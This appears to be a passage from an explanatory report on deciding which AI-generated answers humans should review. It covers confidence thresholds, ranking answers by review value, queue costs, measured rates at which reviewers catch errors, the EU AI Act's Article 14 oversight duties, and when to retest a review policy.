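Comparing agents at a single target can be misleading, though. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to which answers were correct, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. When an agent states only a few confidence levels, there are few possible thresholds for review, and the nearest one for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence levels and could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed every case.

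No clinicians took part in the test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end correctly, so no policy could be more than 90% reliable. At a reliability target of 85%, every agent needed more than 90% of its cases reviewed.

The 90% includes cases that the agent had already got right, so it is not the same as correcting 90% of errors. If Sonnet 5 was equally accurate in both halves of the data, about 46% of the verdicts it sent to review were already correct. To reach its minimum success rate of 67.7%, reviewers would then have to correct roughly 40% of the errors they received, assuming they left the correct verdicts unchanged. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives roughly 45%.

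### When reviewers cannot check everything

If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of answers, they should start with those that offer the largest expected saving for each dollar of review:

review value = p × a × L / k

This is the basic rule rearranged, so a review is worthwhile when its value is above 1. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared a ranking of this kind with one based only on the probability of error. The two rankings can differ sharply. Suppose one answer is 90% likely to be wrong, but a reviewer could correct an error in it only 10% of the time. Another is 50% likely to be wrong, but a reviewer could correct an error in it 90% of the time. If the costs are equal, reviewing the second answer is five times as valuable.

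Park and colleagues created 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly all of the reviews went to wrong answers, whether the answers were ranked by risk or by review value. But only about 43 of the errors chosen by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value. Ranking by risk left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and ranking by review value left 71.6%.

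The improvement came from favoring answers that were easy to repair. In one run, the review-value ranking selected 93% of the answers with a wrong number, which a reviewer could replace from a table, but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. It left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than the risk ranking did, because the researchers had given higher severity scores to the errors that were hardest to repair.

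The test also gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that nobody could correct. A reviewer who cannot work out the right dose of a medicine can still keep a patient from receiving the wrong one. For severe errors, any estimate of the benefit of review should therefore include the chance that the reviewer blocks the answer. Park and colleagues set the values for severity and ease of repair themselves, and no people reviewed the answers, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

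Waiting adds another cost. Suppose each answer already in the queue adds 50 cents to the cost of sending another one. If reviewers are perfect and each error costs $8, the error rate that justifies review rises from 25% when the queue is empty to 4.50/8, or 56%, when five answers are waiting. The weak category, with an error rate of 50%, is then no longer worth reviewing.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, the best policy is to send an answer to an expert when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review plus the delay it causes for later answers. As the queue grows, the system accepts answers it would otherwise have sent to an expert. When an error would be irreversible, an organization may prefer to hold the answer until a reviewer is free.

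A second difficulty is that the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few early results make a type of answer look more reliable than it is, the system may stop sending that type for review and never discover the mistake. The researchers' algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which sends more answers to experts until it has enough results.

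The algorithm was tested in simulations with small Qwen models, with confidence measured by agreement among 20 attempts at each question. On medical questions, this measure was almost useless. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the algorithm. The simulations assumed that experts are always right.

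### How often reviewers catch errors

People do much worse than that in several recent measurements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the judgements wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct judgements. They spotted 51% of the things the system had wrongly reported and 40% of the things it had missed.

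Omissions are also hard to spot in medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI drafts without seeing the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, but if all of them were correct, the clinicians noticed at most about a quarter of the faulty notes.

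*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a more encouraging result. One of the 50 AI drafts the researchers audited described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. But this was a single error, and physicians may notice an invented procedure more easily than a missing detail.

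These rates vary too much for an organization to rely on one measured on another task. The weak category in the example requires reviewers to catch 50% of errors, so a rate of 44% would be too low, while five in six would be easily enough. Reviewers may also notice an error but fail to correct it.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how often reviewers catch errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an AI judge scored 0.94 on false statements that the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors that physicians selected. Human reviewers may also find constructed errors easier to catch, so an organization should model its planted errors on real ones.

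### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and how people use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
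- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

A weakness profile could help with the first requirement. The article does not set an error rate above which a person must review an answer, or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could therefore give its reviewers training and a stop button without knowing whether they notice mistakes.

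The article contains one rule that covers a whole category of results, however confident the system is. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

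Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

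### When to test a review rule again

A review rule depends on the model, its users, the reviewers and the costs. If only the costs change, the organization can recalculate the rule from its existing records without new tests. In the worked example, if the cost of a review rises from $2 to $5, the threshold with perfect reviewers rises from 25% to 62.5%. Chatrath and colleagues likewise recommend recalculating the policy when only the target, the costs or the assumptions about reviewers change.

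A change to the model, its tools or its instructions requires testing the review policy again on new answers. An update could lower the error rate in the weak category from 50% to 20%, making review there a waste of money, while raising it above 25% in a category that nobody reviews. It could also change how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, so a threshold that worked for the old version might accept many more wrong answers, even if overall accuracy had improved.

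A change in users can have the same effect without any change to the model. If a tax assistant for employees opens to people who run their own businesses, the new users' questions may be harder or fall into categories that the original test barely covered. The organization then needs a sample of prompts from the new users. It should choose a new rule for which answers to review using one part of the sample and check the rule on another.

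A drop in the number of errors that reviewers catch is harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers used to correct 40 of the 50 errors among 100 answers and now correct only 20. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful:

| Explanation | Errors among 100 answers | Share corrected | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
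| Reviewers became less careful | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

In both cases, reviewing the category now saves $160 and costs $200. In the first case the organization can safely review less, but in the second it needs to find out why reviewers are missing errors. It can find out which case applies by adding some answers with known errors to the reviewers' queue, or by having a second person recheck a sample of the answers the reviewers approved.

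The organization also needs to check some of the answers its rule accepts automatically, because otherwise nobody would discover new weaknesses among them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar approach for an American food-assistance program, combining reviews of payments that AI flagged as suspicious with ordinary staff reviews. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors with AI-flagged reviews alone, and 25 met it with both kinds of review.

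The random sample has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. If 17 of 100 automatically accepted answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 11% to 26%, which is slightly too wide to rule out an error rate above the 25% threshold. A sample of 400 with the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 14% to 21% and would cost $800 to review.
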